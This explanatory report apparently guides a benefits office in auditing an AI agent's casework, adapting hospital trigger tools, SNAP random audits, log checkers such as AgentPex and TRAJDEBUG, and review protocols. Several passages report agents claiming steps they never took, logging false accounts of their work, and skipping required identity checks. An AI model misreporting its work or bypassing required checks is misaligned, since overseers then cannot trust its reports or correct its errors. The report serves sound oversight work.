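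An office can test whether its approvers really check the agent's proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends inserting harmless but clearly wrong proposals, which are blocked before they take effect. If approvers accept these too, the agent is in practice working unchecked. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving staff between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI, so that they remain able to judge the AI's work.

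### Automatic checks on every case

A program can compare every letter's address with the claimant's record, recalculate every payment and confirm that every decision has an entry in the letter service's list of sent items. Once someone has written such a check, running it on another 50,000 cases costs almost nothing. Tools such as AgentPex, which tests logs against the agent's own instructions, can also check rules that are harder to program. The danger is that a check can stop working without anyone noticing, because a broken check reports no errors, just as a working one does in a month without any.

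Language models can also check work that has no exact rule. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were deleted passages. An office should therefore catch more errors by using several different models, but it still needs a list of what should be there to find omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms.

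Such a checker finds more errors when it opens the sources. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer caught none of the planted defects in AI-written drafts when it couldn't look anything up. It caught 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A model that reads only the agent's finished letter costs little to run but may catch very few errors.

The checker's instructions also affect how many errors it confirms. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used AI models to audit medical notes written by three commercial AI products. With the same model and evidence, changing only the review instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the checker confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. An office that rewords its checker's instructions therefore cannot compare error counts from before and after the change.

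Automatic checks also leave work for people. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports on about 7,000 checks of individual fields in 200 applications. About 76% of the checks needed no human attention, but roughly eight per application did.

### A random audit of clerical decisions

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income Americans buy food. States decide who qualifies and how much they receive, and a permanent random audit, called quality control, measures how accurate those decisions are. The audit was designed for work done by human staff, but the method does not depend on who or what made the decision.

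Each month, every state draws a random sample of households that receive benefits. State reviewers re-examine the file, interview the household and gather new evidence about its circumstances. This lets them find errors that the file alone could not reveal, such as unreported income from a job. States review about 50,000 cases a year in total, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviews about half of them again, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*. USDA uses both sets of reviews to estimate each state's error rate. States must also correct the errors they find.

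The payment error rate is

(dollars overpaid + dollars underpaid) ÷ total dollars of benefits

If a state issues $1 million, overpays $60,000 and underpays $20,000, its rate is 8%.

USDA (2026) announced in June that the latest national rate, for fiscal year 2025, is 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, down from 10.93% the year before. Both rates include mistakes by households and staff but not fraud. States with rates of 6% or more will have to pay 5 to 15% of their benefit costs, in most cases from October 2027.

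The payment error rate omits several kinds of error that matter to a benefits office. It excludes errors up to a threshold, which USDA's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025) raised from $57 to $58. FGA (2025), an American advocacy group, cites a government audit in which errors below the threshold made up 38% of misspent dollars, though the data are old, from 2013. The rate also leaves out wrongly refused applications, late decisions and faulty notices, according to APHSA's *10 Things to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026). Reviewers check a sample of refused and ended claims separately.

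Random audits are also slow and find few errors. States each review an average of about 1,000 cases a year and may learn their error rate too late to act on it, according to the National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways*. At the benefits office's 1% error rate, 1,000 reviews would find about ten wrong cases, which is enough to estimate the error rate roughly but not to list the causes.

At least one developer already audits an agent in this way. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes an agent that fills in forms during health care phone calls. People rechecked every field in a random 2.5% of calls. In two periods at the end of 2025, they corrected 0.117% and 0.17% of fields, and 0.58% and 0.44% of calls, respectively, had at least one corrected field. In 60% of the calls with errors, the cause was speech recognition or the surrounding software. Testing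 the form-filling model alone would have missed those errors.

### Triggers followed by review

Triggers help reviewers find more errors in the same amount of time. A reviewer at the benefits office who reads 100 random cases will find about one error, while one who reads 100 handwritten cases will find about five. But 300 of the 500 wrong cases a month come in on typed forms, and a trigger for handwritten forms would miss them all. An office that uses only triggers will keep finding the kinds of error it already knows about and can miss others.

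According to Sharek, the hospital version takes about 20 minutes per record, and reviewers need training. A trigger that points to a specific discrepancy should take less time, because the reviewer knows where to look. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested something similar on routine court cases in which the defendant never responded. Reviewers who received AI findings with citations were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those who did not, and significantly faster on most legal requirements.

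*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used SNAP audit data to simulate reviews of cases before payment. One method ranked whole cases by their statistical risk of error. Another had an AI system flag specific discrepancies. A third reviewed the flags first, in order of risk, and then searched the unflagged cases.

Simulated error rates were 6% or more in 27 states and districts. The combined method brought 26 of them below 6%, compared with 25 for risk ranking alone and 19 for flags alone. Where both the combined method and risk ranking could get the rate below 6%, risk ranking typically cost about seven times as much. Flags alone fell short because the AI system could not detect income that the household had never reported.

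Some of the difference in cost follows from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. Another assumption is that 80% of flags point to real errors, far above the 5% for handwritten forms. No such flagging system has yet been shown to reach 80% on real SNAP files. The advantage held when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions, but confirming the savings would require a pilot.

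### Why not check everything?

Unlike a hospital reviewer, a program can read every record, so an office might question the need to select cases. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that testing should be based on the agent's full record of steps, because many failures are visible only there.

When an exact rule can detect an error, checking every case is better than checking a sample. If the letter service keeps its own list of items sent, a program can compare that list with the month's decisions and find every letter the agent failed to send. Reviewing only a sample would leave some claimants without their letters. The program can also run this check before a case closes, which prevents harm to the claimant.

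A case can pass every rule and still be wrong. Suppose a claimant writes £560 on the form when the rent is £650. The form, the record, the calculation and the letter all agree, and only the claimant or the landlord can reveal the mistake. Or suppose the agent misreads a handwritten 7 in a date as a 1. If the checker uses the same model to read the form, it may make the same mistake and confirm the wrong date. Wu found this problem in ordinary software, where tests passed because they relied on the same wrong assumption as the code.

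The log can also be wrong about what happened. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study was ordering food through an agent. The log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. A program that checked the order against the log would also have missed the error.

Finally, many rules have no exact test. Deciding whether a claimant had a "good reason" for reporting a change late takes judgment, and Huo and colleagues list the difficulty of defining a correct result among the main obstacles to testing agents. A language model can judge such cases, but people then have to examine its flags. Suppose a model catches 71% of the benefits office's 500 wrong cases and wrongly flags 5% of the 49,500 correct ones. It will produce

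0.71 × 500 + 0.05 × 49,500 ≈ 2,830 flags

of which one in eight is a real error. At five minutes each, they would take about 236 hours to review. The model has checked every case, but each flag is only a clue that a person must follow up, which makes the model a trigger.

Complete logs therefore let an office run triggers on all 50,000 cases instead of a sample, and turn a trigger into an automatic check whenever someone finds an exact rule for the error.

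### Combining the methods

Suppose the benefits office has 200 hours of reviewers' time a month. The split below is a proposal, and the office should adjust it as it learns what its agent gets wrong.

1. **Check exact rules on every case before payment.** This uses almost none of the 200 hours once the checks exist. Each month, someone should feed a deliberately wrong test case to each check to confirm that it still works.
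2. **Keep human approval for actions that are hard to undo.** These might include stopping a claim or writing to a claimant whose address is confidential. At five minutes each, 400 approvals take about 33 hours, and a few planted errors will show whether the approvers are reading.
3. **Audit 200 random cases.** At 20 minutes each, this takes about 67 hours, and more if reviewers phone some of the claimants to check the facts.
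4. **Spend the remaining 100 hours on triggers.** At five minutes each, that covers 1,200 flagged cases.
5. **Code every complaint in the same way as an audit finding.** Reviewers should then ask which check or trigger could have caught the error, and add it.

If one flagged case in 20 is wrong, the triggers will find about 60 errors a month and the random audit about two. But moving the audit's hours to the triggers would leave the office unable to estimate the overall error rate, and it could miss errors for which nobody has yet written a trigger. A new agent needs more random auditing at first because the office does not yet know which clues to look for.

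## Writing triggers for administrative records and agent logs

Until an office has found enough of its agent's errors to write its own triggers, it can adapt those in the Global Trigger Tool, which hospitals use. Their details are medical, but the reasoning behind most of them applies to any kind of record.

### Four hospital triggers

The tool has 53 triggers in six groups. Reviewers look for the general and medication triggers in every record. They use the groups for surgery, intensive care, childbirth and emergency care only if the patient had that kind of care.

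Antidotes are the clearest example. Vitamin K counteracts the blood thinner warfarin, and flumazenil reverses certain sedatives. An order for either suggests that someone on the ward thought a drug was having too strong an effect. The record may not mention a mistake, but it includes the date and time of the order. The reviewer then looks for bleeding or heavy sedation around that time.

A readmission within 30 days is a different kind of clue, because it can point to harm that the record of the first stay doesn't show. Surgical infections and blood clots, for example, may appear only after the patient has gone home. Griffin and Resar tell hospitals to review patients who left more than 30 days earlier, since otherwise some of the readmissions will not have happened yet.

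A transfer to intensive care means someone escalated the case, and the reviewer has to find out why. There was an adverse event if too much sedation stopped the patient's breathing, but not if the patient's chronic lung disease got worse by itself.

The easiest triggers to detect are abnormal laboratory values, such as blood glucose below 50 mg/dl or an INR (a measure of how slowly the blood clots) above 6. Interpreting them still takes judgement, because a patient with very low glucose but no symptoms has not suffered an adverse event.

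Most triggers have innocent explanations. For example, diphenhydramine treats allergic reactions to drugs, but doctors also order it as a sleep aid. Griffin and Resar warn reviewers to expect many triggers and far fewer adverse events.

### Electronic triggers

Reviewers who use the Global Trigger Tool read a random sample of records and look for clues called triggers. With electronic triggers, or e-triggers, a program first searches every record for the clue, and reviewers read only the records that contain it. The examples in *Supratherapeutic drug concentration triggers* include antidote orders and drug levels that are too high.

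A program applies a definition literally, so a loose trigger can produce thousands of useless flags. In *An electronic trigger based on care escalation to identify preventable adverse events*, Bhise, Sittig and colleagues (2017) added a second condition to avoid this. Among 88,428 hospital stays, they found 887 in which the patient went to intensive care or needed a rapid response team within 15 days of admission. Very ill patients often need such care even when the hospital treats them well, so the researchers kept only younger patients with few other illnesses, whose decline was unexpected. Two physicians read the remaining 92 records and found preventable adverse events in 41 (44.6%).

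The physicians read only those 92, so nobody knows how many events were among the 795 that the second condition excluded. But the idea is easy to copy. An appeal is a weak clue on its own, because people also appeal against correct decisions. An appeal from a claimant with one job, one landlord and no other recent changes is more surprising, and a reviewer can check it faster.

### Orders withdrawn and placed again

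The best-studied e-trigger looks for orders that a clinician placed for the wrong patient. It is called retract-and-reorder, and it requires a fixed sequence:

1. A clinician places an electronic order for patient A.
2. The same clinician withdraws it within 10 minutes.
3. The same clinician places the order for patient B within the next 10 minutes.

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, tested whether this sequence indicates an error. They phoned clinicians soon after the program flagged their orders. Of 223 flagged events, 170 were wrong-patient orders, a positive predictive value of 76.2%.

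They used the measure to estimate that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009, or about 1,300 per hospital. A national database of voluntary reports held an average of nine such errors per hospital per year, according to *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures to Capture Violations* (Adelman, 2022). The gap is large even considering that the two figures cover different hospitals and that clinicians have little reason to report an order they cancelled a minute later.

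The phone calls also showed that interruptions explained 80.6% of the errors. Experts had thought that clinicians were clicking on the name next to the right one in a list, but that explained only 10.6%.

The researchers counted enough events to test remedies too. In a trial with 4,028 clinicians, an alert asking them to verify the patient's identity reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16%, and making them re-enter the patient's identification reduced the odds by 40%. In a children's hospital system, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds when the record included the patient's photograph, though they did not assign the photographs at random.

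The same reasoning works for other mistakes. If a clinician withdraws an order and places it again for the same patient with one detail changed, that detail was probably wrong. Adelman reports these predictive values, again from phone interviews:

| What the clinician changed | Share of flags that were errors |
|---|---|
| Dose | 76.7% |
| Route, such as by mouth or into a vein | 85.2% |
| Frequency | 87.3% |
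| Regular or as needed | 78.4% |
| Any order withdrawn within 30 minutes, with or without a replacement | 75.6% |

Surprisingly, looking only for quick withdrawals (last row) was almost as accurate as looking for a changed dose, although it doesn't reveal what kind of error occurred. Faster withdrawals seem more likely to indicate errors. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) describes an older study in which 66% of medication orders that clinicians stopped within 45 minutes were inappropriate, compared with 55% of those stopped within two hours.

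*A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, September 2026), a guide from Adelman's group, shows how to choose the time limits. The group tried different limits for the frequency trigger on about 6.2 million orders. With 5 minutes to withdraw an order and 2 to replace it, the program flagged 5,643 events, and 90% of those they investigated were errors. With 30 and 10 minutes, it flagged 13,186, and the share was 86%. The longer limits more than doubled the number of flags with a small loss of accuracy.

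They also removed false alarms one pattern at a time. A doctor who replaces one 40 mg order with two of 20 mg has not corrected the dose, so the program now ignores that pattern. The size of a change can also help identify errors. Changing insulin from 29 units to 30 may only reflect what the pharmacy has in stock, but changing it from 3 to 30 is probably the correction of an error. A benefits office could similarly ignore a rent that goes from £650 to £651 and flag one that goes from £65 to £650.

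Retract-and-reorder finds only errors that the clinician noticed and corrected within minutes. Spector and colleagues exclude computer-generated orders, so their figures are not evidence about AI agents.

An agent could still leave the same pattern if it saved a rent increase in the record of the wrong Mrs Khan, reversed the entry and saved it in the right record. The records would then be correct, but the office should look at the case anyway, because a letter may already have gone to the first Mrs Khan. The time limits would need to change, because an agent can reverse an entry in seconds, while a clerk who spots the agent's mistake may not correct it until the next day. The office therefore needs separate triggers for reversals by the agent and by staff. Staff reversals are probably the better clue, because someone other than the agent judged that the entry was wrong.

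### Follow-up that never happened

All the triggers so far detect something that happened. A trigger for omissions has to detect a missing step, so it needs four parts: a starting event, the step that should follow, a time limit, and a list of valid reasons for the step not to happen.

*Development and validation of trigger tools in primary care* (Dhamanti, Zairina and colleagues, 2025) describes several triggers. Knoll and colleagues looked for patients whose HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was above 10% and who had no timely repeat test. Their trigger flagged 3,131 of 6,228 patients and was right about 89% of them. However, about 45% of all the patients had missed the repeat test, so flagging patients at random would have been right nearly half the time. Murphy and colleagues' trigger for delayed follow-up of possible cancers was right in 56.0% of flagged cases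 for bowel cancer and 82.3% for liver cancer.

Triggers can flag a large share of the cases they check. *A Virtual Breakthrough Series Collaborative for Missed Test Results*, a trial completed at 11 sites, reports flags on a quarter of abnormal bowel cancer tests and a third of abnormal lung cancer tests. *Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results* reports that an average of 55.5% of abnormal stool tests were flagged in 14 years of US veterans' records. A share that high may mean that follow-up was poor, or that some patients had their follow-up at places whose records the program could not access. Someone has to read a few of the records to find out which.

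A flag is also useful only if someone acts on it. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* describes a randomised trial in which staff alerted clinicians to delayed follow-up by email, then by phone, and finally through their clinical directors. Patients received follow-up and diagnosis sooner, but some clinicians did not respond, which weakened the effect. An office should assign each flagged case to a named person.

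A trigger for referrals has the same four parts. Suppose the benefits agent refers a case to the disability team, which should open it within ten working days. The program flags the case if the team has not opened it by then and nobody has recorded a reason for the delay. The time limit is a compromise. A two-day limit would mostly flag cases that are still waiting their turn, but with a two-month limit, the claimant may already be in debt by the time the case is flagged.

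### Candidate triggers for the benefits office

The triggers below are proposals, and their predictive values are unknown. The numbers in them are starting points that the office should adjust to its own cases.

| Clinical model | Administrative trigger | Data needed | Error it points to | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidote given | A clerk changes the agent's entry within 30 days | Change history with user names | Wrong content | The claimant's circumstances changed again |
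| Readmission within 30 days | The claimant contacts the office again about the same change | Calls, emails and forms, linked to the case | Wrong amount; missing or unclear letter | A question about when the money will arrive |
| Transfer to intensive care | A claimant with simple circumstances appeals or asks for a hardship payment | Appeals and hardship requests; number of recent changes | Misapplied rule; underpayment | The decision was right and the claimant dislikes it |
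| Abnormal laboratory value | The payment rises or falls by more than 30% | Old and new payments | Misread digit; wrong person's record | A new job; a partner moving out |
| Retract-and-reorder | The agent enters a change, reverses it and enters it in another record | Change history or agent log | Wrong person | Two members of one household report the same move |
| Missed repeat test | The office asked for evidence and nothing has happened for 21 days | Requests, incoming documents, case activity | Request never sent; reply not linked to the case | The claimant asked for more time |
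| Missed referral | Another team has not opened a transferred case after ten working days | Transfer list and the other team's queue | Case lost between teams | The team is waiting for a medical report |
| Operation differs from the one planned | The form reports one kind of change and the agent records another | Boxes ticked on the form; fields changed | Wrong process; a second change left out | The claimant ticked the wrong box |
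| Drug stopped abruptly | A payment or supplement gets an end date that no form explains | Payment history; forms | Misread date of birth; wrong person's record | A child reaches the age limit |

The last two models also come from the Global Trigger Tool, whose triggers include an unplanned change of operation and an abrupt stop to a drug.

Some of these triggers fire much earlier than others. The program can compare the old and new payments before any money goes out, while the claimant's second call comes after the harm has begun. Several also depend on people whose behaviour varies. A claimant who finds the phone line exhausting may never call back, so the trigger in the second row will tend to miss the people least able to complain.

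No trigger in the table detects the wrong rent date unless the claimant or a clerk notices it. The payment is normal, the right field changed, and the case is closed. If neither notices, the office has to compare the record with the form or check the agent log to find the error.

### Why "letter sent" proves little

A log includes the agent's own account of what it did. That account is weak evidence for clearing a case, because agents sometimes report steps they never completed.

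An agent's statement may be a guess even when it is true. Sharma and colleagues describe a simulated airline customer, Sophia, who has seven reservations and asks the agent to cancel two. The agent cancels them and announces success without reloading the reservations. The cancellations had gone through, but tools sometimes fail without an error message or return outdated data, and the agent would not have known if that had happened here.

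People's explanations are not always reliable either. Some hospital systems let clinicians cancel an order as "void" and choose a reason. In one study reviewed by Garrod and colleagues, the cancellation was better evidence than the reason given. About 70% of the voided orders were real medication errors, but the reason "wrong patient" was correct only 48% of the time.

The office should therefore compare the agent's statements with records the agent did not write, such as the letter service's list or the disability team's queue. The log also holds some independent evidence, because it stores replies from other systems separately from the agent's messages. If the agent wrote in its notes that it checked the tenancy agreement, but the log has no step that opened it, the reviewer has found a false report.

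Statements that count against the agent deserve more attention. In the RITE tests, agents sometimes wrote that a figure looked inconsistent and then used it anyway. A remark like that is a good reason to open the case.

### Checking logs against the agent's instructions

AgentPex, the tool that Sharma and colleagues built, works in three steps:

1. It converts the log to a standard format containing the agent's standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools and all the messages.
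2. A language model extracts explicit rules from the instructions, such as "verify identity before changing an account", and leaves out anything merely implied. It also predicts the steps and the final result that the customer's request calls for.
3. Language models acting as judges compare the log with each set of rules and give scores from 0 to 100. The overall score cannot be higher than the lowest score on the most important sets.

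The tool extracted 68 rules about what the airline agent may write and 36 about the order of its steps. The method is practical for an office because no one has to write down the right answer for each case in advance.

Sharma and colleagues tested the tool on 424 logs of simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which are now old models. The final result was perfect in 58 of the Claude logs, but the tool found at least one broken rule in 48 of those 58 (83%).

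Most of the violations in the Claude logs were trivial. The most common, writing to the customer and using a tool in the same turn, accounted for 449 of 723. If the benefits office's agent broke rules as often and the office treated every broken rule as a trigger, it would flag about 41,000 correct cases a month. Sharma and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which people stop reading warnings because there are too many.

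Other violations would matter in an office. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 30 times to check the result of a change, and did sums 11 times without the required calculator. The o4-mini agent made account changes seven times without the required identity check. An office could run the whole rule list but send only violations like these to reviewers. It should also count flagged cases instead of violations, because the tool can penalise one mistake under several rules.

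The scores only modestly predicted whether the final result was wrong. The score for the rules about what the agent may write reached 0.68 on the scale used for Advani's detectors, where 0.5 is guessing. At one cut-off, it flagged 48% of the failed cases. A wrong database entry often leaves nothing unusual in the conversation, and an agent can follow its instructions perfectly when the instructions are wrong. For example, if someone has given the benefits agent last year's backdating rule, AgentPex will check that the agent follows that rule.

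The flags seem accurate, though the evidence is thin. People checked 13 reported violations and agreed with all of them. Checking a log took about nine calls to a language model and cost roughly $0.019, plus a one-off cost for extracting the rules. At that rate, checking 50,000 cases a month would cost about $950, far less than the reviewers' time would.

### Tracing a failure to one step

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes the log of a task known to have failed and looks for the earliest step responsible. The system cannot choose cases for an office that does not yet know which ones are wrong, but its checklist is a good source of ideas for triggers.

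Their paper uses "trigger" more strictly, to mean a mismatch that the system can prove with two exact quotations, one from the agent's step and one from whatever the step contradicts, such as the task, an earlier tool result or the agent's own words. The system discards any trigger that lacks either quotation. An office could require the same of any flag that a language model raises, because a reviewer can compare two quotations in seconds.

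The checklist has about two dozen kinds of mismatch. Several would suit clerical work:

- The agent declares the task complete while something the task requires is still missing.
- It reads an error message as success.
- It treats a partial or pending reply as final.
- It relies on an earlier step that does not appear in the log.
- It picks the wrong person or item from a list.
- It repeats an action that has already failed, without changing anything.

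The last of these often points to a symptom. In one of the paper's examples, an airline customer wants an upgrade for no more than $200. At step 25 the agent offers to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline's rules require the same cabin class for the whole reservation. The system then charges for both flights, the payment fails, and the agent tries one payment method after another before handing the case to a person. A trigger for repeated payment attempts would find this case, but a reviewer who started reading at the first failed payment would miss the offer that caused it.

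Logs also contain many errors that no longer matter. Annotators found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, and 50 of those errors were decisive. The agents later repaired 205 of the other 331, or 62%. A trigger that flags every error will therefore waste a lot of time unless it checks whether the agent corrected it.

TRAJDEBUG identified the exact step in 34.1% of cases on average across seven sets of logs, compared with 25.7% for the same language model when asked directly. On the customer-service logs, which are closest to office work, TRAJDEBUG scored 52.75% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.5% when asked directly. TRAJDEBUG was more useful on long programming tasks. A benefits office could reasonably start by asking a strong model to suggest the step, and expect the suggestion to be wrong about half the time.

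### Cheap signals for choosing logs

A simple program can calculate some signals from a log without using a language model. The following are proposals for the benefits office.

| Signal | How to calculate it | What it may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| The case took far more steps than usual | Compare with other cases of the same type | Lost information; repeated attempts |
| A tool returned an error or an empty result, and the case closed as complete | Search the tool replies | Silent failure |
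| The agent did not reopen the record after its last change | Check the order of the tool calls | A change that was never saved |
| The agent entered a value that appears nowhere earlier in the log | Search the earlier text | A forgotten or invented value |

The last signal could catch the wrong rent date, because "1 April" may not appear in the log before the agent types it. The search has to treat "1 April", "01/04" and "April 1st" as the same date, and it will miss the error if 1 April appears on the form for some other reason. It also cannot catch the child's misread date of birth, because the agent wrote down the wrong date when it first read the form and then copied it.

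Some evidence supports using the number of steps as a trigger. Qi and colleagues found more errors per log in longer logs, though they looked only at failed runs. A long log may also reflect a complicated case, so its length should be compared with that of logs from cases of the same type. Advani's word-based detectors are another inexpensive option once the office has reviewed enough cases to calibrate them.

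An office might use these signals first, have a language model examine the flagged logs, and send people only the logs that the model also flags. Each added stage misses some errors, so if the signals catch 60% of the wrong cases and the model recognises 80% of those, reviewers will see 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the wrong cases. The AgentPex test suggests that a model can check a log for about two cents, so it may be better to run both checks on every case and have people review those that either one flags.

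### Piloting and pruning the list

Knoll and colleagues piloted the blood-sugar trigger using a routine that an office can copy almost unchanged. They wrote down which patients the trigger applied to and what counted as missed follow-up. Then they ran the trigger, and clinicians read 20 of the flagged records and noted why any were false alarms. The team revised the definition and drew another 20 records, repeating the process until they learned nothing new.

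In the benefits office, the first 20 cases flagged for a large change in payment might include eight claimants who had started a job. The program can leave out a case if the form shows a new job and the payment falls by about the expected amount. The second condition matters because an agent that enters a monthly wage as a weekly one will also produce a large fall in payment after a new job. The office should record each exclusion and the reason for it, because exclusions can hide errors.

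Some triggers will find too few problems to be worth keeping. *Assessing the development and implementation of the Global Trigger Tool method*, a study of hospitals in Sicily, reports how many adverse events each trigger identified when it was the only one in a record. The use of blood products appeared alone 483 times and identified two adverse events. A return to surgery appeared alone 12 times and identified five. A doubling of certain kidney test results identified none. In a study of dental records that Dhamanti and colleagues describe, the best two of seven triggers were right 23% of the time and the worst two 9%.

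A trigger can be less accurate if the errors it finds cost more. Murphy and colleagues required triggers to be right at least 50% of the time, for practical reasons, but in a benefits office that would rule out some valuable ones. If a reviewer can check 12 flags an hour, a trigger for late rent increases that is right half the time will find six errors an hour, worth £19 each and £114 in total. A trigger for cases lost between teams may be right only once in 20 times, but if each lost case has an expected loss of £200, the cases it finds will be worth an average of £120 an hour.

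Small pilots can mislead, because a trigger that is right 5% of the time has a 0.95^20 ≈ 36% chance of finding no errors in a sample of 20 flagged cases. An office can drop a trigger for minor errors after a sample like that, but it should read more cases before dropping one for serious errors.

Griffin and Resar removed several surgical triggers from the second edition of their tool because those triggers had proved of little use. They tell hospitals that such changes do not affect the figures over time, since reviewers count adverse events, not triggers. This argument is weaker for electronic triggers, because when triggers determine which cases people read, a new list can change the number of errors found even if the agent has not changed. The office should record the date of every change to the list and use the random audit to track the error rate.

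New triggers can come from the same audit. The Global Trigger Tool has a category called "other" for adverse events that a reviewer finds without a trigger, and an office needs one too. Suppose the audit finds that the agent recorded a claimant's monthly rent as weekly, and no trigger had flagged the case. Someone should then look in the record and the log for a sign that could have revealed the error, which here might be a rent several times higher than others in the same street.

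## Sampling and reviewing cases

Triggers like these could easily flag 4,000 of the benefits office's 50,000 cases in a month, and its reviewers have time for about 1,200. The office needs rules for choosing and reading cases, or its results will depend on who picks the cases and how patiently they read them. The Global Trigger Tool's review protocol gives hospitals such rules. In *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, a 2025 systematic review, 75% of the included studies used that tool.

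### The hospital protocol

Griffin and Resar describe the review in detail and give a reason for most of its rules.

1. Every two weeks, the hospital draws 10 closed records at random. A record is closed once the patient has left and staff have finished the discharge summary and the coding. Every eligible record must have the same chance of selection, because the ten stand in for all the others. The hospital makes a new draw each time instead of splitting a monthly batch of 20.
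2. Two reviewers with clinical backgrounds, ideally experienced nurses, go through all ten records separately. They tend to notice different things, and one reviewer alone catches only about 75% of the adverse events.
3. The reviewers look for triggers and do not read the record from front to back. They start with the discharge codes and the summary, then turn to medication and laboratory results, because experienced reviewers have found these parts the most useful.
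4. They stop after 20 minutes, however thick the record is. In early tests, reviewers tended to choose the short, easy records, which would have left out patients with long stays. The limit means that they miss some events in long records, but the tool is meant to track a rate, not to find every event.
5. When reviewers find a trigger, they read only the relevant parts of the record, such as the notes from around the same time. If they find no harm, they go on to the next trigger.
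6. The two reviewers compare their findings and agree on one list.
7. A physician who has not read the records goes through the list with them and has the last word on the number and severity of the events. Some of these decisions are subjective, and other doctors accept the findings more readily if a physician has approved them.

Each reviewer needs about three hours every two weeks, and the physician needs half an hour. The routine is light enough to keep up for years. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) describes a 650-bed Swedish hospital that reviewed 20 random records every month from 2009 to 2012.

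The hospital then reports three rates. The typical results are Griffin and Resar's, from 2009.

| Rate | Typical result | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse events per 1,000 patient days | About 90 | Following the rate over time |
| Adverse events per 100 admissions | About 40 | Explaining the rate to managers |
| Share of admissions with an adverse event | 30 to 35% | Explaining it to lay people, though it hides second events in the same patient |

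Griffin and Resar advise against using the rates to compare hospitals, because some review teams are more skilled than others. The same problem is likely to arise when two offices compare the results of auditing their agents.

### Adapting the steps to an agent

An office should draw its sample from a list that the agent does not write, such as the mailroom's register of incoming forms, and treat a case as closed once its payment and letter are due. If it samples only cases that the agent has marked as complete, it will miss forms the agent never opened and cases the agent abandoned halfway. The sample should also include cases that the agent passed to staff, because the agent may have passed on the wrong ones or left out details.

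Hospitals wait 30 days for readmissions. The office's wait has to cover the first payment, any correction by a clerk and any appeal. If payments are monthly and claimants have a month to appeal, 45 days is a reasonable starting point. The agent could make another 750 errors in that time, so reviewers should read flagged cases as soon as a trigger fires and apply the wait only to randomly drawn cases. The office also has to store the logs and scanned forms for at least as long as the wait.

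Reviewers should know the benefit rules and the record system. They need help from someone who can read a log, but only for the machine fields of the code. A senior decision-maker, such as an appeals officer, can take the physician's role if they did not set up the agent. New reviewers can practise on settled cases without a time limit, as Griffin and Resar recommend for hospitals.

The search for triggers is harder to transfer. Reviewers can start from the trigger in a flagged case, but an unflagged benefits case has none by definition, so a reviewer who only looked for triggers would pass every unflagged case. Reviewers have to rework these cases from the claimant's form, working out the correct entries, payment and letter before they look at what the agent did.

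Reviewers cannot rely on the agent's log alone. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) gives the example of an invented firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window. The firm's policy requires a permission from a separate server, and that server's complete log has none, so the firm's claim is false. For another email, the server's log for that hour is lost. Zhao calls this case "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record. Digital signatures do not solve this problem, because they can show that nobody altered a log but not that the agent recorded everything.

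For each benefits case, reviewers need the original scan of the form and any supporting evidence, the record's change history, the payment, the letter and the letter service's list. If the scan is missing, the result is "cannot tell". The office should count such cases separately, because ten of them in a sample of 200 could contain more errors than reviewers find in the other 190.

A 20-minute limit per case seems about right for reviewing agents' work as well. Annotators of failed runs for *AgentRx* took 20 to 24 minutes per log on average, depending on the kind of task. If a reviewer runs out of time, the case should stay in the sample, marked as unfinished, so that nobody can swap a long case for a short one.

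Administrative work has no equivalent of patient days, because a case has no length of stay. The most useful rate is errors per 1,000 cases. If 100 of the office's 500 wrong cases contain a second error, there are 600 errors in 50,000 cases, or 12 per 1,000. Preventing half of the second errors would lower the rate to 11 per 1,000, but the share of wrong cases would stay at 1%.

### Why 20 cases a month are too few

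In Griffin and Resar's example, reviewers found 48 adverse events in 100 patients over five months, or nearly ten events a month from 20 records. At a 1% error rate, a sample of 20 of the benefits office's cases would contain 0.2 errors on average, and the chance of finding none is 0.99^20 ≈ 82%. If the error rate doubled, the chance would still be 0.98^20 ≈ 67%, so finding no errors in a month is very weak evidence that the agent is working well.

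Some hospitals have a milder version of this problem. *Assessing the development and implementation of the Global Trigger Tool method* reports that reviewers in Sicily found adverse events in only 6.6% of 14,706 records. At that rate, a sample of 20 records would include one or two affected patients.

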